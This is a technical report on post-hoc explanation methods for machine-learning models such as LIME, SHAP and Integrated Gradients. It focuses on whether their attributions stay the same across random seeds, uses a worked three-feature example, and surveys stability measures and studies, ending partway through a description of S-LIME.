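# Invariance requirements for post-hoc explanation methods and the order in which they apply

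## Post-hoc explanations and what is asked of them

A post-hoc explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and one of its predictions and returns an account of which parts of the input the prediction depended on. It is called "post-hoc", meaning after the fact, because it examines the model after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short decision tree. Deep neural networks and ensembles of a thousand trees may predict very well, but nobody can follow their arithmetic from input to output, and people who rely on a prediction, or have to answer for it, want to know what it was based on.

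*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. Although the accuracy figure gave no sign of a problem, explanations of single predictions showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

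Many such explanations are lists of numbers. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) describes a model that prices the average house at 500,000 and one particular house at 600,000. An explanation might attribute 40,000 of the difference to the house's size, 80,000 to its location, and minus 20,000 to its poor condition. An explanation that gives each input feature one importance score is called an attribution, and the procedure that produces it is called an explainer for short.

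Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write an explanation as E(f, x), a function of the model f and the input x. Many explainers also draw random numbers, so two runs on the same model and input can return different scores. The seed s, the number that starts the random number generator, determines these draws, so the full notation here is E(f, x, s). Every other setting, such as the number of samples, is part of E, so changing one gives a different explainer.

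Each of the requirements that matter here varies one of the three arguments, holds the other two fixed, and lays down what the explanation should do:

- **Repeatability** varies the seed. E(f, x, s) and E(f, x, s′) should be the same for any two seeds s and s′.
- **Neighbourhood consistency** moves the input a little. If x′ is close to x, then E(f, x′, s) should be close to E(f, x, s).
- **Separability** also changes the input, but asks for a difference. If x′ is not x, the two explanations should not be identical.
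- **Implementation invariance** swaps the model. If g gives the same output as f for every possible input, then E(g, x, s) should equal E(f, x, s), however differently someone built g.

An explainer that returned the same scores for every input to every model would explain nothing, yet it would meet all of these requirements except separability. This is a good reason not to assess an explainer by any one requirement alone.

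### A function small enough to explain by hand

Take a model with three features:

f(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1 + x2·x3

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where f gives 3. Most explainers also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for object recognition. Here the baseline is (0, 0, 0), where f gives 0. The task is to divide the difference of 3 among the three features.

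Switching x1 from 0 to 1 adds 2 whatever the values of the other features, so that part is easy to attribute. The remaining 1 comes from the product x2·x3 and appears only when both features are 1. The formula doesn't determine how much of it to attribute to each, and explainers divide it differently.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in the newsgroup paper. LIME only needs to give the model inputs and read its outputs, without access to the model's internals. It runs in five steps.

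1. The user chooses the input to explain.
2. LIME perturbs it. In a text it deletes words; in an image it greys out patches. It picks at random how many components to keep, and then at random which ones.
3. It queries the model on every perturbed version and records the outputs.
4. It weights each version by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
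5. It fits a surrogate model to these weighted data. This is a simple model, usually linear, that imitates f near the chosen input. Its coefficients are the attribution.

For texts and images, Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of features in the surrogate so that a person can understand the explanation. The limit has no effect when there are only three features.

The example function has eight possible perturbations, one for each way of switching its three features on or off. If each perturbation enters the fit once and D² is the number of features switched off, the weighted least-squares fit has a coefficient of exactly 2 for x1 and 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) for both x2 and x3. With σ = 1, the latter is about 0.73, so the attribution is (2, 0.73, 0.73). A very large σ gives all eight versions nearly equal weight and lowers the scores for x2 and x3 to about 0.5, while a very small σ raises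 them towards 1. With σ = 1, the surrogate is also slightly off at the input itself, where it gives 2.93 instead of f's value of 3.

The example has only eight combinations, but a text of fifty words has about 10^15 subsets. LIME can only draw a sample of them, so its explanation depends partly on chance. Ribeiro and colleagues report timings for 5,000 samples. The example shows what can happen when the sample is far too small. If one run draws only the full input and the three versions with a single feature switched off, the fit gives (2, 1, 1). If another run draws only the baseline and the three versions with a single feature switched on, the fit gives (2, 0, 0). The runs differ only in their seed, but x2 is half as important as x1 in the first and irrelevant in the second.

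In practice, LIME uses more than four samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation introduces sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Measurements are needed to show how large the effect is at realistic sample sizes.

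### Shapley values, exact and estimated

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP family of explainers on it, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the earnings.

The recipe is to start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. The amount a feature gets depends on which features came before it, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. Three features have six orders:

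| Order of switching on | Change credited to x1 | to x2 | to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Whichever of x2 and x3 is added second receives credit for the whole product. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each receives 0.5. The three values add up to 3, the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

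The same average has a second form that runs over sets of features rather than orders. Write v(S) for the output of f when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest sit at the baseline. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For x2, there are four possible sets S. Adding x2 to the empty set or {x1} changes nothing. Adding it to {x3} or {x1, x3} changes the output by 1, with weights 1/6 and 1/3 respectively. The weighted sum is 1/2, as in the table.

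A Shapley value is exact only relative to a stated way of removing features. The calculation above replaces an absent feature with its baseline value, a method Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Lundberg and Lee instead average the model's output over the values the absent features might take, given the ones that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the versions in use give very different results.

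The amount of computation is the larger practical difficulty. The set formula needs the output for every subset of features, and there are 8 subsets for three features and over a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the limit of exact calculation at about twenty features in general. Beyond that, exact values are generally feasible only if the model has structure to exploit, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes, listing linear models, decision trees, Gaussian processes and a few others.

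Trees are the best-known case. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents Tree SHAP, an algorithm that goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of all feature subsets would end up in each leaf. It doesn't have to list the subsets, and it draws no random numbers. Its running time grows as T·L·D², for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. A hundred trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each take about 230,000 steps, up to a constant factor, while thirty features have about a billion subsets. The algorithm can treat each tree separately because the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of their Shapley values. In the example function, this means that the term 2·x1 is attributed to x1 and the product can be handled separately.

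For a model without such structure, users have to estimate the Shapley values. One way is to draw some orders at random and average over them. In the example, a single random order gives x2 either 0 or 1, and the average over many draws approaches the exact value of 0.5. Another way is Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which is closely related to LIME. They proved that a linear surrogate recovers the Shapley values if the fit uses one particular set of weights, no penalty for complexity, and all the on/off combinations. On the example function, these weights force the surrogate to give 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, and they count the other six combinations equally. The result is (2, 0.5, 0.5), compared with (2, 0.73, 0.73) for LIME with σ = 1. With many features, Kernel SHAP also has to use a random sample of the combinations.

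There are many other designs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms, which differ in how they remove a feature and how they keep the amount of computation manageable. Knowing that somebody "used SHAP" is therefore not enough to tell whether repeating the calculation would give the same scores.

### Gradients, and which explainers involve chance

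For a neural network, scoring features by their gradients takes less computation. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly, and standard software computes it in one backward pass through the network. At (1, 1, 1) the gradients of the example function are 2, 1 and 1. Some methods use the gradients directly, while others multiply each by the value of its feature, which changes nothing here because every feature equals 1. The scores add up to 4, one more than the total to be shared among the features, because x2 and x3 each get credit for the whole product.

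Gradients have a worse problem where a function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero, although it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients, their remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the feature's change from its baseline value. In the earlier three-feature example, the gradient for x2 equals the current value of x3, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 0.5. The attribution is (2, 0.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley values. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points, which involves no randomness.

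So the seed has no effect on plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Tree SHAP, or Shapley values computed from every subset. It does affect LIME, Shapley values averaged over sampled orders, and Kernel SHAP when there are too many combinations to list. It also affects some gradient methods. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the gradients of many copies of the input, each with random noise added, to remove speckle from image explanations. On the example function, if the gradients keep their signs, its score for x1 is always 2, but its score for x2 is 1 plus the average noise added to x3.

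### Four requirements and their many names

Papers use the same few terms for different requirements. Under the heading "Explanation Invariance", *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) calls an explainer "stable" if it gives the same explanation for the same input and "consistent" if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. Honegger uses "identity" for the same-input requirement and "stability" for the similar-input requirement. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses "consistency" for the same-input requirement, as does *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025).

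| Requirement | Sokol and Flach | Nauta and colleagues | Honegger | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | stable | consistency | identity | consistency |
| Neighbourhood consistency | consistent | continuity | stability | continuity |
| Separability | – | part of contrastivity | separability | – |
| Implementation invariance | – | part of consistency | – | – |

Sokol and Flach's "consistent" also requires that explanations of the same input be comparable across different models, or across training runs of the same model. This requirement has no separate row. It resembles implementation invariance but is broader, since two training runs seldom produce models that agree on every input.

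"Consistency" and "sensitivity" also have conflicting meanings that can mislead even a careful reader. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values have a property they call "consistency", which differs from the meanings above. It requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, the feature's score must not fall. A sampled SHAP estimate can therefore vary from run to run even though the Shapley values it approximates are "consistent". Subhash and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean how much an explanation changes when the input changes, and users generally want little of it. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for a desirable property, which requires a feature to receive a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and get different predictions.

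The rest of this report uses the names in the left-hand column, even where the original papers use different ones. It uses "repeatability" in Honegger's strict sense, so an explainer that needs a fixed seed to produce the same explanation twice is not repeatable.

### Why test behaviour rather than correctness

For most models, an explainer cannot be tested in the natural way, by comparing its scores with the correct ones, because nobody has the correct ones. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that getting them would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, and people want an explanation because they lack that knowledge.

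The example suggests that knowing the model completely does not settle which attribution is right. Several are defensible: (2, 0.5, 0.5) from Shapley values, (2, 1, 1) from gradients, and (2, 0.73, 0.73) from one setting of LIME. Moving the baseline to (0, 1, 0) changes the Shapley values to (2, 0, 1), because x2 then no longer differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case, the product of two features, and conclude that both baselines give valid answers to different questions. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value splits it evenly, and they considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

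Judging whether an explanation makes sense does not show whether the explainer is accurate. An odd explanation may come from an explainer that misreports a sound model, or from one that faithfully reports a bad model, as with the newsgroup classifier. Nauta and colleagues stress that visual inspection cannot distinguish these cases. They also found that, of 312 papers introducing an explanation method, one in three offered only selected examples as evidence that the method worked.

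Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for a way to evaluate explanations by experiment. One common test is to remove the pixels with the highest scores and check whether the prediction collapses. But the prediction may collapse only because an image with missing pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training. They could think of no experiment that would separate the side effects of altering the data from the effects of a faulty model or a faulty explanation method, so they turned to axioms, including implementation invariance.

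Researchers can test an explainer on data built so that the correct explanation is known. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that plants give-away words in a set of texts, verifies that the trained model uses them, and then checks whether the explainer ranks them near the top. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the evaluation methods from 362 publications into 41 groups, and the largest group, with 119 sources, was data sets with a built-in answer. These tests are useful for comparing explainers, but they are less help to someone with a credit model already in use and no planted words in it. Dembinsky and colleagues hold that only tests run on the given model and its explanations can assess quality where the model is deployed.

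Repeatability and the other requirements compare explanations with one another, so testing them doesn't require a correct answer, planted or otherwise. The value of a pass is debatable, as the explainer with constant scores shows, but a failure can be informative. If two runs on the same model, input and settings give x2 scores of 0.3 and 0.7, we can tell that at most one is right without knowing the correct score.

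## Repeatability: the same input explained twice

Repeatability as defined so far requires two runs on the same model and input to give exactly the same scores. *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations* (Gawantka, Just and colleagues, 2024) discusses the problem for software that screens job applicants. A model scores each applicant's profile, and an explainer is meant to show recruiters, applicants and regulators how each entry affected the score.

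Suppose two applicants submit identical profiles and get the same score. An explainer that relies on sampling may still rank years of experience as the most important factor for one and the degree for the other. This difference comes only from the sampling, so the employer would have no reason to prefer either explanation.

Gawantka and colleagues look at LIME, SHAP and CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility), which scores a feature by how far the model's output can move as that feature varies. All three draw random samples and so fail the strict form of the requirement. Gawantka and colleagues therefore add a weaker one, "reliability", under which explanations for the same input and model need only be highly similar. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) had already relaxed the requirement for LIME in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, calling repeated explanations stable when they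 are "statistically equal".

The weaker form needs a distance between explanations and a tolerance. One way to write it, for a tolerance ε and a small probability δ, is

P( dist(E(f, x, s), E(f, x, s′)) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where s and s′ are independent random seeds. Setting ε and δ to zero brings back the strict form. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, define the failure of this condition: "explanation multiplicity" is present when two runs differ by more than a chosen threshold with at least a chosen probability. The version with a tolerance is statistical repeatability, and whether an explainer has it can depend heavily on the distance.

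### Where the chance comes in

LIME samples perturbations, and Shapley estimators sample feature orders or subsets. Kernel SHAP samples only when there are too many features to evaluate every subset. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which introduced the evaluation toolkit LEAF, notes that the official software by default evaluates up to 2F + 2^11 subsets for F features. This covers every subset for up to 11 features, and with more features the software uses a random selection.

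The background data are a less obvious source of variation between runs. In practice, SHAP takes the values of absent features from a sample of training rows, so the explanation changes if each run draws new rows. Suppose half of the training rows in the example are (0, 0, 0) and half are (0, 1, 0), the two baselines that gave x2 Shapley values of 0.5 and 0. The Shapley values for a larger background are the averages over its rows, so x2 gets 0.25 on the full training data. Estimates from K random rows vary around this value with a standard deviation of 0.25/√K, which is 0.025 for 100 rows. This error remains even if the run evaluates all eight feature subsets and makes no other approximation.

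Some models are random themselves, so their explanations can vary even if the explainer draws no random numbers. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at every prediction, and the spread of the predictions indicates how uncertain the network is. Retraining differs because it produces a new model, but it can also change how explanations rank features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found an unstable order in 23% of feature pairs across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds.

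### Scores can settle when rankings do not

Averaging over random feature orders shows the effect of sampling in its simplest form. In the example function, where a single order gives x2 either 0 or 1, the average for x2 over m independent orders has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 · 0.5 / m) = 0.5/√m

This comes to 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, but enough orders will bring the scores within any tolerance above zero.

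Sampling more orders does not make the ranking of x2 and x3 more repeatable. Their exact Shapley values are equal, but their estimates cannot be equal when the number of orders is odd, because each feature would need the credit for the product in exactly half of the orders. One must rank higher, and by symmetry each does so with probability 1/2. Two runs therefore disagree about second place half the time, whether they use 3 orders or 10,001. An even number of orders allows a tie, but the probability of a tie is 8% at 100 orders and keeps falling as the number grows.

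More sampling does help when two features are only nearly tied. If the function gains a term 0.1·x2, the exact values are 0.6 for x2 and 0.5 for x3. A run with 101 orders still ranks x3 above x2 about 16% of the time. With 1,001 orders, fewer than one run in a thousand makes this error.

Rankings can also be more repeatable than scores. A feature whose score varies between 3 and 5 ranks first in every run if no other score exceeds 1. An explainer can therefore pass a test on scores and fail one on rankings, or the reverse, and which test matters depends on what the user sees. A user can tell that the order means little from "x2: 0.503, x3: 0.497", but not from a list of the two most important features. Hwang and colleagues note that people typically read explanations as ranked lists.

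### Measures, and what they overlook

An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes two approaches. Some researchers count identical explanations, and others calculate how far apart the runs are. For the first approach, let R runs on one input give the explanations e₁ to e_R. The share of identical pairs is

2 / (R(R − 1)) · Σ over r < s of 1[e_r = e_s]

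where the bracket is 1 if the two explanations match and 0 otherwise. Honegger's identity test belongs to this family. The measure treats a difference in the tenth decimal place like a reversed ranking. In the example it even moves in the wrong direction: two runs match with a probability of about 1/√(πm), which falls as m grows and the estimates improve.

LEAF uses "reiteration similarity" instead. It takes the set of features with non-zero weights in each explanation, Φ(g), and averages the Jaccard similarity over pairs of runs:

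mean of |Φ(g) ∩ Φ(g′)| / |Φ(g) ∪ Φ(g′)|

The result is 1 if every run selects the same features and 0 if no two runs share any. It ignores the weights and order of the selected features, as *To trust or not to trust an explanation* acknowledges. It also depends on how many features the user asks for. In the example, the top feature is always x1 and the top three are always the full set, so asking for one or three features gives a similarity of 1. Asking for two gives 2/3, because the top two are {x1, x2} in some runs and {x1, x3} in others.

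Visani and colleagues give LIME two indices, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is close to LEAF's measure. If every explanation keeps p features, and F_α and F_β are the sets that two runs select, then

VSI = 100 · mean over pairs of |F_α ∩ F_β| / p

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights. For each run and each selected feature it forms a 95% confidence interval,

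coefficient ± 1.96 · √(estimated variance)

with the variance from the theory of weighted ridge regression, the kind of linear fit LIME uses. For each feature it records the share of run pairs whose intervals overlap, and then it averages these shares over the features. Visani and colleagues wanted a proper test of whether the coefficients are equal, but the standard one breaks down because ridge regression deliberately biases its estimates. They settled on overlap instead.

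Overlap is a lenient criterion. If the variance formula is right and two runs differ only by sampling noise, their intervals fail to overlap in about 0.6% of cases, however large the noise, because noisier coefficients have wider intervals. A CSI near 100 can therefore occur even when coefficients change a great deal from run to run. A low CSI is more informative, since it means the runs differ by more than the formula predicts, for instance because they selected different features.

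Gawantka and colleagues also use confidence intervals, but for the average score over c runs:

mean ± 1.96 · (standard deviation)/√c

One measure of repeatability runs the explanation method several times on the same input, computes a confidence interval for each feature's mean attribution, and averages the interval widths over the features. This width measures how precisely the runs estimate the mean, so it shrinks as runs are added, and a thousand runs give an interval a tenth as wide as ten runs do. An applicant who receives the output of a single run still faces the full standard deviation between runs.

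Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compare the scores directly. They define inconsistency as the mean L1 distance between the first explanation and those from m other seeds:

(1/m) · Σ over j of ‖E₀(x, f) − E_j(x, f)‖₁

The L1 distance sums the absolute differences in each feature's score. It registers every change in a score, but it depends on the scale of the scores, so a value of 0.1 may be trivial for one model and large for another. It also does not show whether the order of the features changed. Because every comparison involves the first run, an unusual first run affects the whole result.

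The last measure comes from Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. It averages a similarity between an explanation u and the explanations uᵐ from M other seeds:

(1/M) · Σ over m of sim(u, uᵐ)

For "sim" they use the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores and, separately, Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the two rankings. The cosine stays at 1 if every score doubles, and large scores dominate it. Spearman's ρ ignores the size of the scores, and a swap at the bottom of the ranking counts as much as one at the top.

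The table compares most of these measures on one explainer, using the example function. It shows their expected values for two independent runs that average over random orders. CSI is missing because it applies only to LIME.

| Measure | 101 orders | 10,001 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identical pairs | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Mean L1 distance | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.999 | 1.000 |
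| Reiteration similarity, top two features | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| VSI, top two features | 75 | 75 |
| Mean Spearman's ρ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With a hundred times as many samples, the L1 distance improves tenfold, the share of identical pairs gets worse, and the three measures based on selection or rank do not change. LEAF and VSI also give different values for the same disagreement, so their values are not interchangeable.

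Schiller and colleagues found an extreme case of this on real data. They were explaining a network's uncertainty rather than its predictions, by running an explainer on many dropout versions of the network and taking the variance of each feature's score. On a wine-quality data set with 11 features, the SHAP version reached a cosine similarity of 0.964 between seeds but a Spearman's ρ of only 0.005, which means the rankings were practically unrelated. This is probably because the features were almost tied. The entropy of the SHAP scores, which measures how evenly they are spread, averaged 2.378, close to the maximum of 2.398 for 11 features. Variances are never negative, so eleven of similar size have a high cosine similarity whatever their order.

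These numbers do not apply to ordinary SHAP explanations. The method assumes an explainer without sampling noise, and Schiller and colleagues included SHAP and LIME expecting them to do badly. Integrated Gradients, which draws no random numbers, scored 0.979 and 0.967. Its remaining variation came from the model's dropout.

### Early tests of LIME and SHAP

Visani and colleagues tested their indices on loan data pooled from several Italian financial institutions, covering 56,311 applicants, about 3% of them bad payers. They trained a model made of many decision trees on 20 features, then ran LIME ten times on one correctly classified good payer, keeping seven features each time. The explanations were consistent with well-chosen settings, but a poor choice of kernel width (the σ in LIME's weights) and ridge penalty produced a different explanation on every call. Calculating the indices took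 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so computing time is no reason to skip the check in a case like this. Visani and colleagues caution that LIME's explanations may be consistent across runs and still be "not really close" to the model.

LEAF's broader tests ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 100 inputs from four data sets, with six kinds of classifier. On the smallest data set, with 10 features, SHAP could list every subset and its reiteration similarity was perfect, while LIME was highly stable only for linear and logistic models. On the other data sets, with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP had to sample and its selections also varied. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* concluded that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. Neural networks and support vector classifiers, which are among the models that most need explaining, had the least repeatable explanations.

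Dai and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They compared six explainers on data about credit, student performance and criminal justice, mainly to test whether explanations are worse for some demographic groups than for others. They used five extra seeds per input and found low inconsistency almost everywhere. Only MAPLE, which like LIME fits a simple model near the input, often had larger values. But they measured L1 distance, and as the example shows, ranks can change often even when distances are small.

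### SHAP with a fresh background

Hwang and colleagues tested both scores and ranks. They used four data sets and five types of model, and explained every test case five times with the trained model held fixed. For each run, they drew a new background of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. They compared all ten pairs of runs for each case.

On Give Me Some Credit, a data set for predicting serious payment problems, 0% of pairs, after rounding, had scores that differed by more than the chosen threshold. But 10% to 65% of pairs had top three features that differed by more than the threshold, depending on the model and on how the run drew its background. Hwang and colleagues call this an "illusion of stability".

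Part of the contrast comes from the thresholds. The test on scores used Euclidean distance, with a threshold derived from a random model that spreads a total importance of 0.4 over the features. For ten features, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. More than a fifth of the total importance would have to move from one feature to another between runs to reach it. In the test on the top three features, replacing a single feature was enough to exceed the threshold. A rate of 0% on the score test is therefore only weak evidence of stability, and the two percentages are not on a common scale.

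The figures for the leading feature involve no threshold and are stronger evidence. These are for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly drawn background rows:

| Data set | Features | Test cases | Run pairs with different leading features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
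| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Repeatability at the top of the list thus varies about tenfold between data sets under the same procedure. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several features have small, similar scores on Give Me Some Credit, so modest changes are enough to reorder them. This would be the near-tie from the example, although they do not claim to have shown that it is the cause. It would also fit their finding that a confident prediction does not guarantee a repeatable explanation. On this data set, the explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

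The experiments also help separate the effect of sampling background rows from that of sampling feature subsets. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, and the runs could evaluate all 1,024 subsets, so the background rows are the likely source of the variation. Increasing the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all the training rows as background reduced the rate to roughly zero. German Credit has 65,536 subsets, of which the runs evaluated at most 1,024. Even with all 790 training rows as background, the top three differed in 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural models, so the sampled subsets must account for at least part of the disagreement.

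Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant from the German Credit dataset whom the model classes as a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. One run of the explanation method names the credit amount, the number of existing credits and the loan's duration as the main reasons. Another names savings, the checking account and credit history instead. An applicant who wanted to improve her chances would get quite different advice from these two runs. Over five runs, the rank of "existing credits" varied between 2nd and 11th.

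The case is real but far from typical. For the median applicant in the same data set, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs, while no feature did so for this applicant. A lender who checked a handful of average cases could easily miss such an applicant. Checking everybody is slow, since a single run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

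### How much of a ranking to trust

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They run the explainer many times, estimate the distribution of each feature's scores, and measure how little two distributions overlap:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If both are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and their averages are Δ apart, it equals (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all at least a threshold distance from one another. Conti and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9, which for bell curves requires the averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations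 apart.

Unlike the simpler measures, this one accounts for both the variation in the scores and the gaps between them. Its weakness is that it compares the top k features only with one another, not with the feature just below them. In the example function, the scores of x2 and x3 have the same distribution, so their distance is 0 and the top three cannot pass. But x1 is well separated from both, so the explanation counts as 2-stable even though x2 and x3 are equally likely to rank second. An appendix adds the missing check in a version for groups, which requires every feature in the group to be separate from every feature outside it. Under this version, {x1} passes and {x1, x2} fails.

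Conti and colleagues themselves point out a further problem with tied features. Two features with the same average score can appear well separated if one varies much more than the other. If both scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation twelve times as large is enough to pass the 0.9 threshold, even though the order of the two features is meaningless.

The experiments ran each explainer 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four data sets. Besides LIME and SHAP, they included DiCE, which looks for altered inputs that receive a different prediction, and an explainer that returned random scores. For a random forest, SHAP's scores were almost identical from run to run on the Churn and Diabetes data, and LIME's k never matched SHAP's on either. On Heart Disease, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for 74% of inputs, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's for 36%, with ties counting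 for both. DiCE did poorly, and on the Mobile data random scores equalled or beat it for 82% of inputs.

Conti and colleagues found near-identical SHAP scores across runs, whereas Hwang and colleagues found a different leading feature in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The most likely explanation is that the two teams varied different things. Conti and colleagues used a common background data set for LIME and SHAP and apparently did not redraw it between runs, so SHAP's scores could vary only through the sampling of subsets, and with few features there is little or no such sampling. Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows every time. Both results can then hold for the same software. SHAP is close to strictly repeatable with few features and a constant background, but its leading feature can change as often as Hwang and colleagues report when 100 background rows are newly drawn for each run.

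## Making an explainer repeatable

The variation between runs comes from sampling, so the obvious remedy is to take more samples. Other remedies change how the explainer samples or avoid sampling, and most have drawbacks other than longer computing time. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, count instability among LIME's five main problems and warn that easing one can worsen another.

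### More samples, and when to stop

Averaging several short runs is no better than doing one long run with the same total number of samples. For Shapley values, averaging ten estimates from 100 random orders each is equivalent to a single run with 1,000 orders. For LIME, the single run is better. LIME usually fits its surrogate by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so shrinks the scores towards zero. Short runs shrink the scores more, and averaging them does not correct this.

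*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proposes sampling until the largest standard deviation of any score is a small share, say 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the example function the gap is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the standard deviation for x2 has to fall below 0.015. An explainer that averages over random orders needs about 1,100 of them to reach this threshold, and even then x2 and x3 are equally likely to rank in either order. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) applies a similar rule to many predictions at once by taking the median across them, so up to half of the explanations may be noisier than the threshold.

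Paired sampling removes some of the noise without extra computation. *SHAP@k* (2023) mentions a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs every randomly drawn combination of features with its opposite. When sampling orders, the equivalent is to follow each order with its reverse. In the example, x2 gets the credit for the product in one order of the pair and x3 gets it in the other, so a single pair gives both exactly 0.5. The result is exact only because no term of the function involves more than two features. For a product of three, pairing halves the variance.

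### S-LIME: sampling until the selection settles

When there are many features, LIME shows only a few of them, and small sampling errors can change which ones it selects. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer data set with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features, but only three features appeared in every run.

The selection step adds features to the surrogate one at a time. At each step it computes the residual, the part of the model's output that the surrogate doesn't yet account for, and adds the feature most strongly correlated with it. If two candidates are close, a new sample may reverse their order. S-LIME tests for this before it adds a feature:

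1. It draws n perturbed samples, queries the model on them and weights them as LIME does.
2. It finds the two candidates most correlated with the residual. For each, it averages the product of the residual and the feature's standardised value over the samples, which gives ĉ₁ for the leader and ĉ₂ for the runner-up.
3. It checks whether the lead is large enough to survive a repetition with new samples:

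   ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α · √(2v/n)

   Here v is the estimated variance of the difference between the two products in a single sample, and Z_α is the cut-off of the normal distribution for an error rate of α (1.645 for 5%). The factor 2 is there because both the present run and the imagined repetition are noisy.
4. If the lead passes, S-LIME adds the leader and returns to step 2 for the next feature.
5. If the lead fails, S-LIME takes the test's p-value, p, and estimates how many samples would have been enough:

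   n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

It then draws a sample of that size and starts again from the first feature. It stops once it has selected the number of features the user asked for.

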